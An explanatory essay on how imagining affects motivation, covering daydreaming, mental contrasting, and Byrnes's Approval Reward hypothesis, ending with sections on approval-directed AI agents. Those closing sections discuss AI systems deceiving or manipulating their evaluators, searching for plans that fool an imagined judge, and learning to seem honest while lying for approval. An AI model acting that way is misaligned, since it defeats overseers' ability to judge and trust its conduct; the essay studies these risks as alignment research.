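A daydreamer chooses her own scenes, whereas these participants couldn't know which sentence would appear next. If the student always imagines passing, the learning rule brings her expectation closer to the imagined reward each time, and the error shrinks towards zero. Dabas and colleagues do have evidence that the imagining itself mattered, since activity in the striatum fitted a response lasting the full eight seconds of imagining better than a brief response to the sentence. But they showed only that people learn from imagining scenes they didn't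 choose, not that people can keep surprising themselves.

People eventually get their exam results, but they may not learn equally from good and bad ones. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) discusses a study of university students' real grades. The students were more likely to revise their expectations after a grade that was better than expected than after one that was worse. A student who does badly in a mock exam may therefore stay more optimistic than she should.

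### What optimism costs

Believing an overly rosy picture of the future feels good but leads to worse decisions. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) presents an economic model of this trade-off, in which people enjoy looking forward to good things but must act on the same beliefs they enjoy. Someone who thinks she will be rich next year is happier today but saves too little. In the model, the beliefs that would make her happiest on average over her life are usually somewhat optimistic.

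A simple case shows why. Suppose the student underestimates by b hours how much revision she needs. The prospect of an easier May gives her b units of pleasure in advance. She then revises b hours too little, which costs her 0.1b² units in the end. The net effect is

b − 0.1b²

If she underestimates by one hour, she gains 1 and loses 0.1. At five hours she gains 5 and loses 2.5, her best net result, and at ten hours the gain and the loss are equal. Skipping the last hour of revision does little harm because an accurate student would stop when one more hour was barely worth the effort. Economists call the gain first-order because it grows in proportion to the bias, and the loss second-order because it grows with the square of the bias.

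Brunnermeier and Parker prove a similar result for an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one. Her well-being is

½ × (expected utility by her own beliefs + expected utility by the true odds)

If an investor with accurate beliefs shifts a little probability from a bad outcome to a good one, she immediately enjoys anticipating the future more. Her actual prospects hardly change, because she had already chosen the best amount of risk, and a small change from there makes almost no difference. So unless the two assets have the same average return, accurate beliefs never make her happiest. With the beliefs that do, she either takes a bigger risk than an accurate investor would or bets the other way.

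In this model, the harm from acting on false beliefs limits optimism, so people should be more accurate when mistakes do more harm. Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and people who publish gambling odds do predict very accurately. But they are describing which beliefs would be best, and they admit that their account of how a brain might arrive at them is speculative. The limit also applies only to beliefs. In the model, a person without a lottery ticket can't believe that she will win. She can still happily imagine winning, and as long as she doesn't spend as if she had won, she loses only time.

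### When the limits fail

Appetite and bodily needs are therefore the main restraints on a daydreamer who isn't fooled by her own fantasies, and for some people they aren't enough. The psychologist Eli Somer coined the term maladaptive daydreaming for "extensive fantasy activity that replaces human interaction" or interferes with study, relationships or work (quoted in *Introducing the addictive daydreaming scale*). In *Maladaptive Daydreaming*, Jendričko, Sutara and colleagues (2026) describe people who often spend hours a day in stories with complex characters and plots, typically triggered by music, films or time alone.

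*Maladaptive daydreaming should be included as a dissociative disorder in psychiatric manuals*, a 2025 position paper, gives an early estimate that 2.5 per cent of people have the condition, with higher rates among younger adults. It also reports that unemployment and suicide attempts are common among people with the condition. These figures do not show that daydreaming causes the harm. The definition includes only people whose daydreaming distresses or impairs them, so any study of them will find distress and impairment. Many also have problems with attention, anxiety, obsessions or depression, and people who lose their jobs have more time to daydream. Treatments aimed at the daydreaming can reduce it and substantially improve well-being. This is better evidence that daydreaming adds to people's troubles, though therapy may also help them in other ways.

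Neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11, the two main diagnostic manuals, lists maladaptive daydreaming, and researchers disagree about what it is. The position paper classes it with the dissociative disorders, in which people become detached from their surroundings or themselves. *Introducing the addictive daydreaming scale* treats it more like an addiction that begins with pleasure and relief and takes up more and more time. *Differential diagnosis between maladaptive daydreaming and ADHD* points out that immersive daydreaming is not in itself a disorder and can be an enjoyable pastime for people with vivid imaginations.

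Maladaptive daydreamers generally know that their fantasies are not real. *Navigating the diagnostic challenges of maladaptive daydreaming*, a 2026 case report on a 17-year-old, gives this awareness as a way to distinguish the condition from psychosis. So disappointed expectations and the harms of overoptimism would do little to stop them.

It is harder to see why maladaptive daydreamers don't lose their appetite for fantasy. Ainslie allows for exceptions and discusses a fictional one, J. Henry Waugh, the lonely accountant in a novel by Robert Coover. Waugh runs an imaginary baseball league by rolling dice, and is devastated when a rare throw requires him to kill off his favourite player. The dice supply the surprises that ordinary daydreams lack. An intricate plot might also supply some surprises for a maladaptive daydreamer, though without dice she can still change the ending.

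Poor alternatives could also keep her daydreaming after most of the pleasure has gone. In the project example, if finishing gave a reward of 5 instead of 20, it would no longer make up for the four steps of drudgery, and the agent would daydream for ever, however faint the imagined reward became. Relief may matter as much as pleasure. People use these fantasies to escape loneliness, but hours of solitary fantasy can make them lonelier, and they then need relief again by the next evening.

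## Which kinds of imagining help people act?

A student who pictures passing chemistry may get more done if she also pictures what stands in her way. Oettingen calls this mental contrasting, and recommends it to counter the loss of energy that positive fantasies seem to cause. Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019), in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, divide it into three steps. The student first chooses a wish that matters to her, such as passing. She then imagines the best part of fulfilling it, perhaps the relief of reading her results. Finally, she identifies what in herself most holds her back, such as a habit of picking up her phone whenever a question gets hard, and imagines that happening. This last step spoils the pleasure of the fantasy, and she must then either deal with the habit or reconsider the wish.

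For imagining to help people act, they have to imagine the future they want before they think about the present. Oettingen and Gollwitzer give the example of a woman who has an application to finish and an invitation to a party. If she has just imagined the joy of being accepted, she sees the party as a threat to it. If she thinks about the party first, she doesn't see it that way and may well go. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, argue that a person has to see the present as standing in the way of the future, as well as having both in mind. Later experiments by Oettingen's group support this, finding that people who imagined the future first more readily classed features of their own lives as obstacles than people who used the reverse order, at least when they expected to succeed.

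### Effort that follows the odds

In one of the experiments from 2001, students named their most important wish about family or friends, such as "getting closer with my mother", and rated how likely it was to come true. They all listed good things about the wish and obstacles to it. The researchers then split them into four groups. One group imagined the good things and then the obstacles, one imagined them in the reverse order, one imagined only the good things, and one imagined only the obstacles. Immediately afterwards, the students said how energetic they felt, and two weeks later they reported when they had taken the hardest steps towards the wish.

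Students who had imagined the good things and then the obstacles felt energetic and acted at once if they thought their chances were good, but had little energy and took a long time to act if they thought their chances were poor. In the other three groups, energy and speed depended less on the students' chances. Since everyone had listed both the good things and the obstacles, the difference came from what they imagined in detail and in what order. The students reported their own actions, but other experiments in the same paper used independent raters to judge effort and performance, with similar results.

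Mental contrasting therefore ties people's effort to their chance of success, rather than simply making them try harder. Suppose that students who only daydream revise for five hours a week whatever their chances, while students who contrast revise for ten hours multiplied by their chance of passing. A contrasting student with an 80 per cent chance then works for eight hours, and one with a 30 per cent chance works for three. If the average chance is 50 per cent, the contrasting students average five hours, the same as the daydreamers. Contrasting also doesn't work by making people more hopeful. According to Oettingen and Gollwitzer, people's expectations before and after it are almost perfectly correlated.

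The theory's prediction about poor prospects is less well supported. It says that when people contrast a wish they think hopeless with the obstacle to it, they will link that obstacle less strongly with the action that would overcome it. In the failed 2026 replication that FORRT lists, people with low expectations who had done this contrasting did not differ significantly from those who had thought about something irrelevant (p = .339).

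In *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low-expectancy tasks*, Sevincer, Plakides and Oettingen (2022) falsely told 85 students at a German university that they had unusually high creative potential, so that they would expect to do well on a creativity test. Everyone wrote for two minutes about the best thing that doing well would bring. One group then wrote for two minutes about the main obstacle, such as tiredness, and the other about the second-best thing. As a measure of energy, the researchers used how forcefully each student's heart contracted, which they assessed from the delay between the electrical signal that starts a beat and the opening of the aortic valve.

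Instead of the creativity test, the students got a different mental task and were told it was meant for gifted people, so that they would expect to do badly. Those who had written about the obstacle showed more energy and did better. In a second experiment, schoolchildren who had contrasted a wish about other people tried harder at finding typing errors. Contrasting can apparently produce energy that people then put into whatever task comes next. A teacher could use this to get more effort on a dull worksheet, but a student who contrasts her wish to pass and then sees a dirty kitchen may clean it instead of studying.

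The heartbeat experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether imagining the obstacle raised energy or imagining a second pleasure lowered it. An earlier study, *Mental contrasting and goal commitment*, suggests that imagining the obstacle raised it. According to Sevincer and colleagues, students who only imagined their wish coming true showed no change in blood pressure, while those who contrasted the wish with the obstacle showed a rise if they expected to succeed and a fall if they didn't. The lack of change in the first group counts somewhat against the claim that positive fantasies drain energy, which is based partly on experiments in which blood pressure fell.

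### Adding a plan

Someone who has found her obstacle can also decide in advance what to do about it. Gollwitzer calls this an implementation intention, and it takes the form "if X happens, then I will do Y". The student might resolve that if she reaches for her phone during a hard question, she will put it in the hall and read the worked example. Contrasting identifies the obstacle for the "if" part, and the plan means she doesn't have to decide what to do when she least wants to work.

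Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, allow a rough comparison. *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* (2019) covers mental contrasting, with and without a plan, for goals such as eating better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) covers goals of all kinds, but only in studies that combined mental contrasting with plans. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) covers children's use of plans. The effects in the table are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations.

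| Technique | Goals or people | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Health, up to 4 weeks | 0.28 | *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* |
| Contrasting | Health, up to 3 months (5 studies) | 0.38 | *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* |
| Contrasting and a plan | Health (7 studies) | 0.28 | *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* |
| Contrasting and a plan | All goals (24 studies) | 0.34 | Wang and colleagues |
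| A plan | Children (42 studies) | 0.31 | Breitwieser and Reinelt |

An effect of 0.28 means that the average person who used the technique did better than about 61 per cent of those who didn't. Two experiments that compared the techniques directly, one on snacking and one on bargaining, found that combining contrasting with a plan worked better than either technique alone. They are better evidence on whether a plan helps than the figures above, which show no benefit from adding one but come from studies with different goals and participants. Still, there are only two such experiments, and Oettingen and Gollwitzer co-authored both studies.

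The true effect of the combination is probably below 0.34. Among the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled, the smaller ones tended to report larger effects, which usually means that some small studies with weak results were never published. A standard correction for this reduced the estimate to 0.24. The average effect was 0.40 in published studies and 0.27 in unpublished ones. Wang and colleagues were somewhat reassured that this difference was not statistically reliable, but only five of the studies were unpublished. Oettingen was also an author of at least ten of the 21 articles.

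The largest studies are the least encouraging. Kizilcec and Cohen gave people on online courses an eight-minute exercise in contrasting and planning, then checked who completed the course. Their two experiments included 13,909 people, 87 per cent of all participants in the meta-analysis, and found effects of 0.09 and 0.06. Wang and colleagues used a method that gives small studies more weight than their share of participants, so these results lowered the average less than their size would suggest. The exercise helped learners in individualist cultures but not those in collectivist ones. A short online exercise may also be a weak version of the technique. Without these two experiments, the effect was 0.47 when an experimenter guided people in person and 0.28 when they worked from a document.

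Wang and colleagues also did not find that contrasting worked better for people with higher expectations. The effect was 0.30 in the studies with higher average expectations and 0.48 in those with lower ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a poor test of the theory, because only nine studies measured expectations and all of their averages were above the middle of the scale. Most researchers had told people to choose a goal they could reach, so the trials provide little evidence on whether contrasting gets people to drop hopeless goals.

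Two recent trials had very different results. *Online Mental Contrasting with Implementation Intentions for changing snacking behavior* (González-González, Solier-López and colleagues, 2025) compared the combined technique with a sham exercise and with the usual treatment for excess weight. People who learned the real technique improved much more on every measure of snacking, and their body mass index fell further. The reported p-value for body mass index, .006, doesn't match the test statistic, which gives about .02, but the difference is statistically significant either way. The trial is unusually informative because the sham group did little better than the usual-treatment group.

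By contrast, *A Mixed-Methods Cluster Randomised Waitlist-Controlled Trial of a Goal-Based Behaviour Change Intervention* reports no clear benefit among 225 staff at 28 British workplaces. Four weeks after the exercise, staff rated their progress towards a health or well-being goal 0.19 points lower on a seven-point scale than staff who had only thought about their wishes. Plausible effects ranged from −1.08 to 0.71, so a useful benefit remains possible. Anxiety also rose unexpectedly. Focus groups suggested one reason for the lack of clear benefit, which was that the exercise targeted motivation while many of the barriers staff faced were external.

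### Picturing the revision instead of the result

A student can also imagine the work instead of the result. She sees herself sit down after dinner, open the chapter on acids, get stuck on the third question and look up the method. Psychologists call this process simulation. In outcome simulation, she imagines reading that she has passed. *On the Dangers of Overthinking* (Clayton McClure, Cole and Barzykowski, 2025) describes an influential experiment by Pham and Taylor (1999) that compared the two. Students who imagined the steps needed to succeed got better grades than students who imagined an ideal outcome. The analysis linked the benefit to more planning and less anxiety about the test.

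Process simulation is close to ordinary planning because the student uses her world model to find out what comes next. She may notice, for example, that she has lent someone the textbook. The simulation also gives her little imagined reward to enjoy in place of a real one, since few people enjoy picturing themselves balancing equations. This fits the earlier finding that people threw darts better after imagining misses and corrections than after imagining a perfect game. *Emotion*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, describes this kind of imagination as indispensable for solving any complicated problem.

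According to Oettingen and colleagues, process simulation helps people who have already committed to a goal, while contrasting helps people decide whether to commit. A student who can't bring herself to care about chemistry probably needs to think about why she wants to pass before she pictures herself studying.

Clayton McClure and colleagues tested whether contrasting, which means imagining success and then an obstacle, helps when students do it without being told to. About three weeks before an exam, psychology students at a Polish university wrote down whatever came to mind about doing well in it. The researchers classed 32 of them as contrasting and 29 as imagining only success. The two groups' grades did not differ reliably, and students' expectations predicted their grades no better among the contrasters. Contrasters whose minds often wandered to the exam got especially low grades.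 The researchers suggest that these students may have dwelt too much on what could go wrong.

However, the students chose their own way of thinking, so this was not an experiment. Some may have thought constantly about obstacles because they were badly behind. The classification was also rough. The researchers coded the texts in Polish and again in English, and the two codings agreed only 77 per cent of the time. The study is better evidence about the worrying students do unprompted than about a guided exercise that lasts a few minutes.

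### Making a distant exam count tonight

Imagining might also help by making a distant payoff weigh more in a decision now. This is one hope for episodic future thinking, which means picturing a particular event in one's own future. The formula for hyperbolic discounting, A / (1 + kD), shows how it could work. Suppose an evening's revision is worth 100 to the student on results day, which is 30 days away, and a film is worth 30 tonight. If her impatience, k, is 0.1 per day, the revision is worth

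100 / (1 + 0.1 × 30) = 25

and she watches the film. If picturing results day in detail halves her impatience, the revision is worth

100 / (1 + 0.05 × 30) = 40

and she revises. Merely enjoying the picture would not have this effect. If it gives her 10 units of pleasure whatever she does next, it adds 10 to both options, and the film still wins by 40 to 35. To change her choice, the imagined payoff has to count in favour of revising and not of the film.

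The earlier experiment in which imagining a large sum made students more patient about money does not clearly show this benefit. The students may have chosen to wait because they valued the later payment more, or because imagining the money had partly satisfied their want for it.

If they had to earn the payment, only the first would have more reason to work for it. The experiment only asked people to choose between sums, so it can't distinguish between the two. The distinction matters because a savings account requires only waiting, but an exam also requires revision.

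### A rival who wasn't there

Minsky's fantasy about Professor Challenger, which kept him working when he was falling asleep, had almost no truth in it. He writes in *The Society of Mind* that this sort of problem never interested Challenger. *Emotional Exploitation* adds that the real man worked in a totally different field and was a close friend, though the two had recently argued. Minsky disguised him with the name of a character from Arthur Conan Doyle's novel *The Lost World*, according to the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*.

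Minsky didn't need to believe the fantasy for it to work. He suggests that most parts of a mind never deal with the world directly and react to whatever other parts supply, so an imagined rival can provoke real anger. This is a guess about a single episode, which he introduces with "Let's make up a theory of how this worked", though the episode is easy to recognise. Unlike a daydream about success, his fantasy gave him no success to enjoy. He imagined that someone else was about to solve the problem, which made it more urgent to solve it himself.

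Contrasting and process simulation also leave the work still to do. A student who has pictured her phone habit, or the third question on acids, has not imagined passing the exam. In a 2014 experiment that Oettingen and Gollwitzer describe, people contrasted a wish, and researchers then told half of them that they had already fulfilled it. Contrasting no longer energised that half. The result suggests that the energy comes from the unfinished goal and not just from imagining, though it is unsurprising that people stop striving for what they think they have.

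Unpleasant fantasies also have risks. Minsky warns that someone who makes himself too angry will forget what he wanted to do, and someone who doesn't get angry enough will drift off again. In his other example, Celia resists a chocolate cake by imagining a friend looking gorgeous in a new bathing suit. If her jealousy turns to gloom, she may eat the whole cake. In an exercise for the MIT course *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 2007), a tired student keeps studying by remembering failing a test. That might well get her through an evening, since students in the energy experiments felt more energetic after imagining a contest going badly than after imagining a win. But if she did it every evening in the weeks before the exam, she might become one of the students who think about it constantly and do worse.

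## Can imagined approval replace real approval?

When remembering a failed test no longer keeps her awake, the student might imagine that her chemistry teacher can see her. The teacher knows nothing about it, but the student opens her book and feels a little proud. Steven Byrnes believes that this pride is a real reward from the same brain circuit that makes praise pleasant. If so, an imagined audience could have some of the effects of a real one. Some of those effects are bad, since students worked less after an experimenter noticed their intentions to study. But an audience can also lead people to behave more honestly, and people can imagine one at any time.

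### From praise to pride

Byrnes's 2025 hypothesis of Approval Reward begins with a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that responds to how other people seem to feel. A friend's happiness produces pleasure and a friend's distress produces displeasure, while the effects reverse for an enemy. The response is stronger when the other person seems important. The circuit produces Approval Reward when a friend or idol feels good while thinking about you. The student gets it when her teacher smiles at her answer, and gets negative reward when her teacher frowns.

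As with the spider that is out of sight, just thinking about a pleased teacher is rewarding, though Byrnes calls the imagined version a "faint echo" of the real thing. But the imagined reward is immediate, and the student can get it without anyone's cooperation.

People therefore get into the habit of briefly checking how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. Over 16 waking hours, that is about once every six seconds. Suppose real praise gives a reward of 10 once a week, and each imagined check gives 0.01. The checks then add up to 700 a week, compared with 10 from praise. These values are invented, but they show how a faint, frequent reward could come to matter more than a strong, rare one.

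On this account, pride is often the feeling of giving oneself Approval Reward. Byrnes noticed that when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he immediately wants to reread the post. He suspects that as he rereads, he is imagining, at the back of his mind, that person reading and liking each paragraph.

The habit may also affect which desires people regard as their own. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she will tend to think of walking as what she truly wants and of reading as a bad habit she gives in to. If they admire readers instead, she will tend to see the two the other way round. According to Byrnes, thinking about oneself usually involves thinking about how one looks to others, so the desires that others admire feel better to think about.

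### How good is the evidence?

The claim that real approval is rewarding has the most support. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have reinforced and punished behaviour since early in human history, and that norms spread partly in this way. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) builds a similar idea into simulated agents. Each agent's reward is

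r = r_e + r_i

Here r_e is the payoff from the game and r_i is an internal social reward, which depends on how the agent's contribution compares with the group's average. The paper cites brain research, including a 2008 study by Izuma, Saito and Sadato, to support the idea that people have rewards of this kind. It also reports that the agents do not "live off" the internal reward, so a social reward need not displace the external one. But the internal reward depends on what an agent actually contributes, so these agents can't earn it by imagining that they contributed.

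There is less evidence that imagined approval is rewarding. The closest evidence is the experiment by Dabas and colleagues, in which some of the scenes participants imagined had an acquaintance being kind to them, which is at least similar to approval. But the experiment didn't test whether people seek out such thoughts. The figure of 10,000 a day is a guess. Byrnes also says that, as far as he knows, neuroscientists haven't yet found the cells that would register someone as a friend or an enemy.

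Byrnes also thinks sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward, and he uses this to explain psychologist Martha Stout's observation that they tend to play for pity. Unlike sociopaths, most people would lose Approval Reward by doing so. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he adds that sociopaths have weak Sympathy Reward, and that those who seek dominance do so because of a different drive. This is consistent, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a sociopath's craving for status can be attributed to the other drive.

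Other researchers doubt that a single reward could explain so much. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) follow Adam Smith in separating the desire for a good reputation from a felt obligation to do what others expect. They point out that someone who cared only about reputation would only want to appear to follow the rules. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes another view, that people have psychological mechanisms dedicated to learning, obeying and enforcing norms. Byrnes's simpler account uses imagined approval to explain how people who want to look good come to want to be good.

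However, Byrnes's account does not easily explain how enforcement began. Punishing a rule-breaker wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign of good values, so something else must have started it. Byrnes suggests that people first punished others out of anger at those who made their own lives worse, and that punishment began to win approval once everyone had learned what such anger usually meant. He admits he has not worked out how this first step happens in the brain.

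Ainslie's theory of appetite gives another reason for doubt. If people can reward themselves with imagined approval every six seconds, it should become less rewarding. It may stay rewarding because people don't fully control what the person they imagine thinks of them. A student who has spent the evening on her phone will find it hard to picture her teacher being delighted with her, so she would have to open the book to get that approval. But she could also picture her teacher congratulating her in August on results she hasn't earned, and Byrnes's hypothesis doesn't rule out that being rewarding. So imagined approval is more likely to help her work if she imagines her teacher judging what she is doing tonight.

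### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes gives his main example of a benefit in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest himself. He would love Hugh's approval. Suppose he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex had been honest when he hadn't. Alex has to think about the trick before he can carry it out, and as he does, he imagines Hugh's reaction. The Hugh he imagines knows the whole plan and is appalled. This makes the plan unpleasant to think about, so Alex drops it.

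Some numbers show how this differs from seeking Hugh's future approval. Suppose Alex has botched a job. If he lies about it and Hugh believes him, Hugh's approval is worth 10 to him. If Hugh catches him, it is worth −20, and the chance of that is 5 per cent. Owning up would earn him 4 for candour. Judged by the approval he can expect, lying is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

and he should lie. The better he gets at lying, the stronger the case becomes, reaching 10 when Hugh has no chance of finding out. But if Alex judges each plan by how Hugh would react to it now, knowing everything, lying scores −20 and owning up scores 4. His skill as a liar makes no difference.

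Real people presumably respond to both real and imagined approval. Let w be the strength of imagined approval relative to real approval. Lying is then worth 8.5 − 20w to Alex and owning up is worth 4 + 4w, so he owns up only if w is more than about 0.19. If he is certain that Hugh will never find out, w has to exceed 0.25. Imagined approval could therefore be too weak to keep him honest. Byrnes accepts this and says Alex may deceive Hugh if other considerations outweigh his pride.

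Imagined approval may also help explain why people keep their attention on a suffering friend when looking away would feel better. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that they do so partly because they enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate people whom others would admire. He thinks this also explains why people who relieve someone's suffering often end up feeling better than they did before they knew about it. In such cases, the imagined reward leads to actual help.

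### Approval-directed agents

Alex resembles the approval-directed AI agents that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in the 2010s. These agents would do only what their human supervisors would want them to do. For example, they would not lie to a supervisor, because the supervisor wouldn't want that.

An AI that maximises a person's evaluation has a reason to deceive or manipulate that person. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski called this the hard problem of wireheading and presented a possible answer, which is to have the person evaluate the AI's plans using their present judgement. A plan to brainwash the person would please them afterwards, but they would rate it badly beforehand. This is the same approach as judging plans by present goals, except that it relies on a person's judgement.

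No supervisor could evaluate every plan an AI considers. A person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, so an AI doing years of work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI would have to consult a learned imitation of its supervisor instead, and Demski raised two problems with that. The imitation may come to differ from the real supervisor. It is also limited to the supervisor's knowledge, so it can't evaluate an idea for a futuristic technology that the supervisor wouldn't understand.

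Byrnes doesn't think that the training methods Christiano suggested would solve these problems. He does conclude from Alex that the arrangement is possible, since at least some humans, who are generally intelligent agents, already use an imagined person to judge plans. But the human case helps little with the second problem. Byrnes says that a physicist might take pride in acting in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate string theory. Such an imagined judge can assess how honestly the physicist works, but not whether the equations are right.

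### Who corrects the imagined judge?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that if what Alex imagines Hugh approving of differs from what is actually good, no feedback will correct the mismatch. Dai also doubted that imagined approval commonly motivates serious work. He couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who worked mainly for the approval of fictional or historical figures, and thought that people in these fields mostly want approval from living people.

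Byrnes replied that he isn't interested in what people mainly do. If a few people sometimes act on pride even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it, then a brain can work that way, and he can try to learn how. This answers Dai's doubt about how common the motive is, but not the objection about grounding, because a brain could well have such a motive and still be wrong about what is good.

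*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to show why consulting the judge more often would not fix the error. It studies agents that learn from other people's evaluations. In simplified form, each evaluation is

feedback = R* + b + ε

where R* is what the action is truly worth, ε is random noise and b is the evaluator's bias. Noise averages out over many evaluations, but bias does not. Suppose a flattering lie is truly worth −0.2, and the Hugh whom Alex imagines is too lenient by 0.5. His verdicts will average 0.3 whether Alex consults him ten times or 10,000 times. The paper calls evaluators sycophantic if they reward whatever the agent already prefers. An imagined evaluator seems especially likely to be sycophantic, since the agent who wants the approval is also the one imagining it.

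Alex can misjudge what Hugh would approve of, or he can judge Hugh correctly when Hugh is wrong about what is good. If Hugh is real and alive, meeting him may correct the first mistake, but it won't correct the second. A commenter on Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) makes a related point about compassion, noting that for most of history people who saw slaves suffer every day had no moral objection to slavery. A slaveholder who imagined that his neighbours approved of him may have been right. Real approval therefore ties imagined approval to other people's opinions, which may be wrong.

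### Plans that fool the judge

Alex Turner raised a different problem in 2022. An agent that wants a good verdict from a judge has a reason to look for plans that the judge will overrate, even if the agent can't tamper with the judge. Turner's example is an agent that wants plans Albert Einstein would rate highly if he thought about them for a while. The agent can't tamper with Einstein, because he is dead, but it can still search for a plan that he would overrate.

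Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, while the second cares about working hard. When friends start talking about a video game before class, the second child walks away because he wants to learn the maths and expects that he would otherwise daydream about the game during the lesson. The first child has a reason to look for something that the mother he imagines would count as hard work, whether or not he learns anything.

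The danger grows with the number of plans an agent considers. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is terrible but the imagined judge would rate it superb. An agent that considers three plans has about a 0.003 per cent chance of finding such a plan. An agent that considers a million is almost certain to find at least one, and will probably choose it if it picks the plan with the highest score. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a judge that is secure against a planner of comparable intelligence. He thought approval-directed agents would be safer if they could choose only among a few simple actions, but not if an action could be, say, three paragraphs of English.

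Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the second child has a similar problem. Somebody has to give him his values, and they may get them slightly wrong. He might value challenging work instead of hard work, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Considering only two or three plans doesn't guarantee safety either, because it matters how the agent came up with them. Turner granted that the second child can make terrible mistakes, such as letting a friend operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. But he doesn't look for such mistakes, whereas the first child benefits from finding them.

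Alex is somewhere between the two children. He isn't searching through a million plans for the one the imagined Hugh would like best. But if thoughts of Hugh's approval are rewarding, so are thoughts that make a bad plan seem acceptable to Hugh, such as the thought that Hugh would rather not know. Byrnes's account makes this likely. He lists several ways to avoid the displeasure of someone's disapproval, including not thinking about the person, deciding that they are unimportant or an enemy, and wrongly feeling that they approve. Each brings relief, so people have a motive to do it. For example, a student who can't face her teacher's imagined disappointment may decide that the teacher is an idiot instead of revising.

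### Without real people

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues both sides of whether pride would last without real social contact. The pessimistic argument is that people occasionally need to actually win approval or get caught. People's behavior tends to deteriorate when they live in isolation or have unchecked power over others. Approval Reward can make the problem worse for powerful people, because they can choose their company and flatterers are pleasant to have around.

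His optimistic side replies that some people care how a cartoon character would judge them. They can't be doing this to win the character's approval, because the character doesn't exist. The pessimist answers that some fans write themselves into stories in which their hero compliments them, and the optimist dismisses this as very uncommon. Even if it is rare, it clearly shows how imagined approval could replace action, because the fan invents the good deed too and doesn't have to do anything good to enjoy the praise.

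Byrnes concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive extreme differences in power only under certain conditions. The best evidence for optimism is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Even if that description is fair, Lee is only one case, and he had plenty of social contact.

The pessimist thinks people need contact because of how the brain learns its snap reactions to what is good and bad. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how this might work for compassion. The brain has built-in detectors for faces, voices and human touch. When they detect a person, the brain updates its model of which situations involve people and their feelings. When nobody is there, the model still triggers reactions but stops learning. This is useful because otherwise people might gradually learn that harming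 absent friends has no unpleasant consequences.

If imagined approval works in the same way, then picturing a lenient Hugh 10,000 times would not by itself retrain Alex's reactions. But then only real people could correct those reactions if they were wrong.

### The updating dilemma

Anyone building such a judge into an AI would have to decide how long it should keep learning, which Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". For example, an AI might learn its snap reactions from a system that labels behaviour as honest or dishonest.

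If the AI keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually meet situations where the labels no longer match what its designers meant. For example, new methods of persuasion might make people label misleading answers as honest. The AI would then learn to feel good about misleading people. If it stops learning from labels, its reactions stay fixed while its understanding of the world changes, so those reactions gradually lose their original meaning. Suppose an AI has learned to like being helpful, and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. This is helpful in some ways and not in others. A person would think it over and keep checking how each possibility felt. Byrnes worries that an AI whose reactions no longer update might decide almost at random, or avoid doing anything unfamiliar.

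The commenter who mentioned slavery is less worried about this second risk. Language models such as Claude can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing and later training. The commenter thinks people also learn much of their morality from culture and argument, not only from innate social reactions. Byrnes has answered a similar objection by arguing that such cases are more familiar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

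Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but if he has to choose, he mostly favours letting the AI keep learning, as people do. He hopes the AI would use foresight to protect its values. In 2025 he suggested that pausing some updates helps explain why people stay kind to those they cannot see, but he has since corrected this. He now says that pausing updates produces things like phobias and caution, and that kindness depends on the reward function responding to the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy.

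### Two routes to pride

How an agent comes to take pride in honesty may affect whether it wants to be honest or only to look honest. Byrnes describes two routes to pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he takes it up and enjoys imagining their approval. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine. He is excited to meet others who love it and comes to admire them, and then feels proud of being the sort of person they would admire.

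The person-first route lets an AI's designers choose whose approval matters to it, but not what it learns to do to get that approval. If Hugh praises an AI 100 times for seeming honest, and it was actually honest 80 of those times, seeming honest predicts praise better than being honest does. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is also easier to learn, because how the AI comes across directly affects how Hugh reacts. He expects this route to produce an AI that would lie, cheat and steal for approval, and doubts that sincere honesty would develop first.

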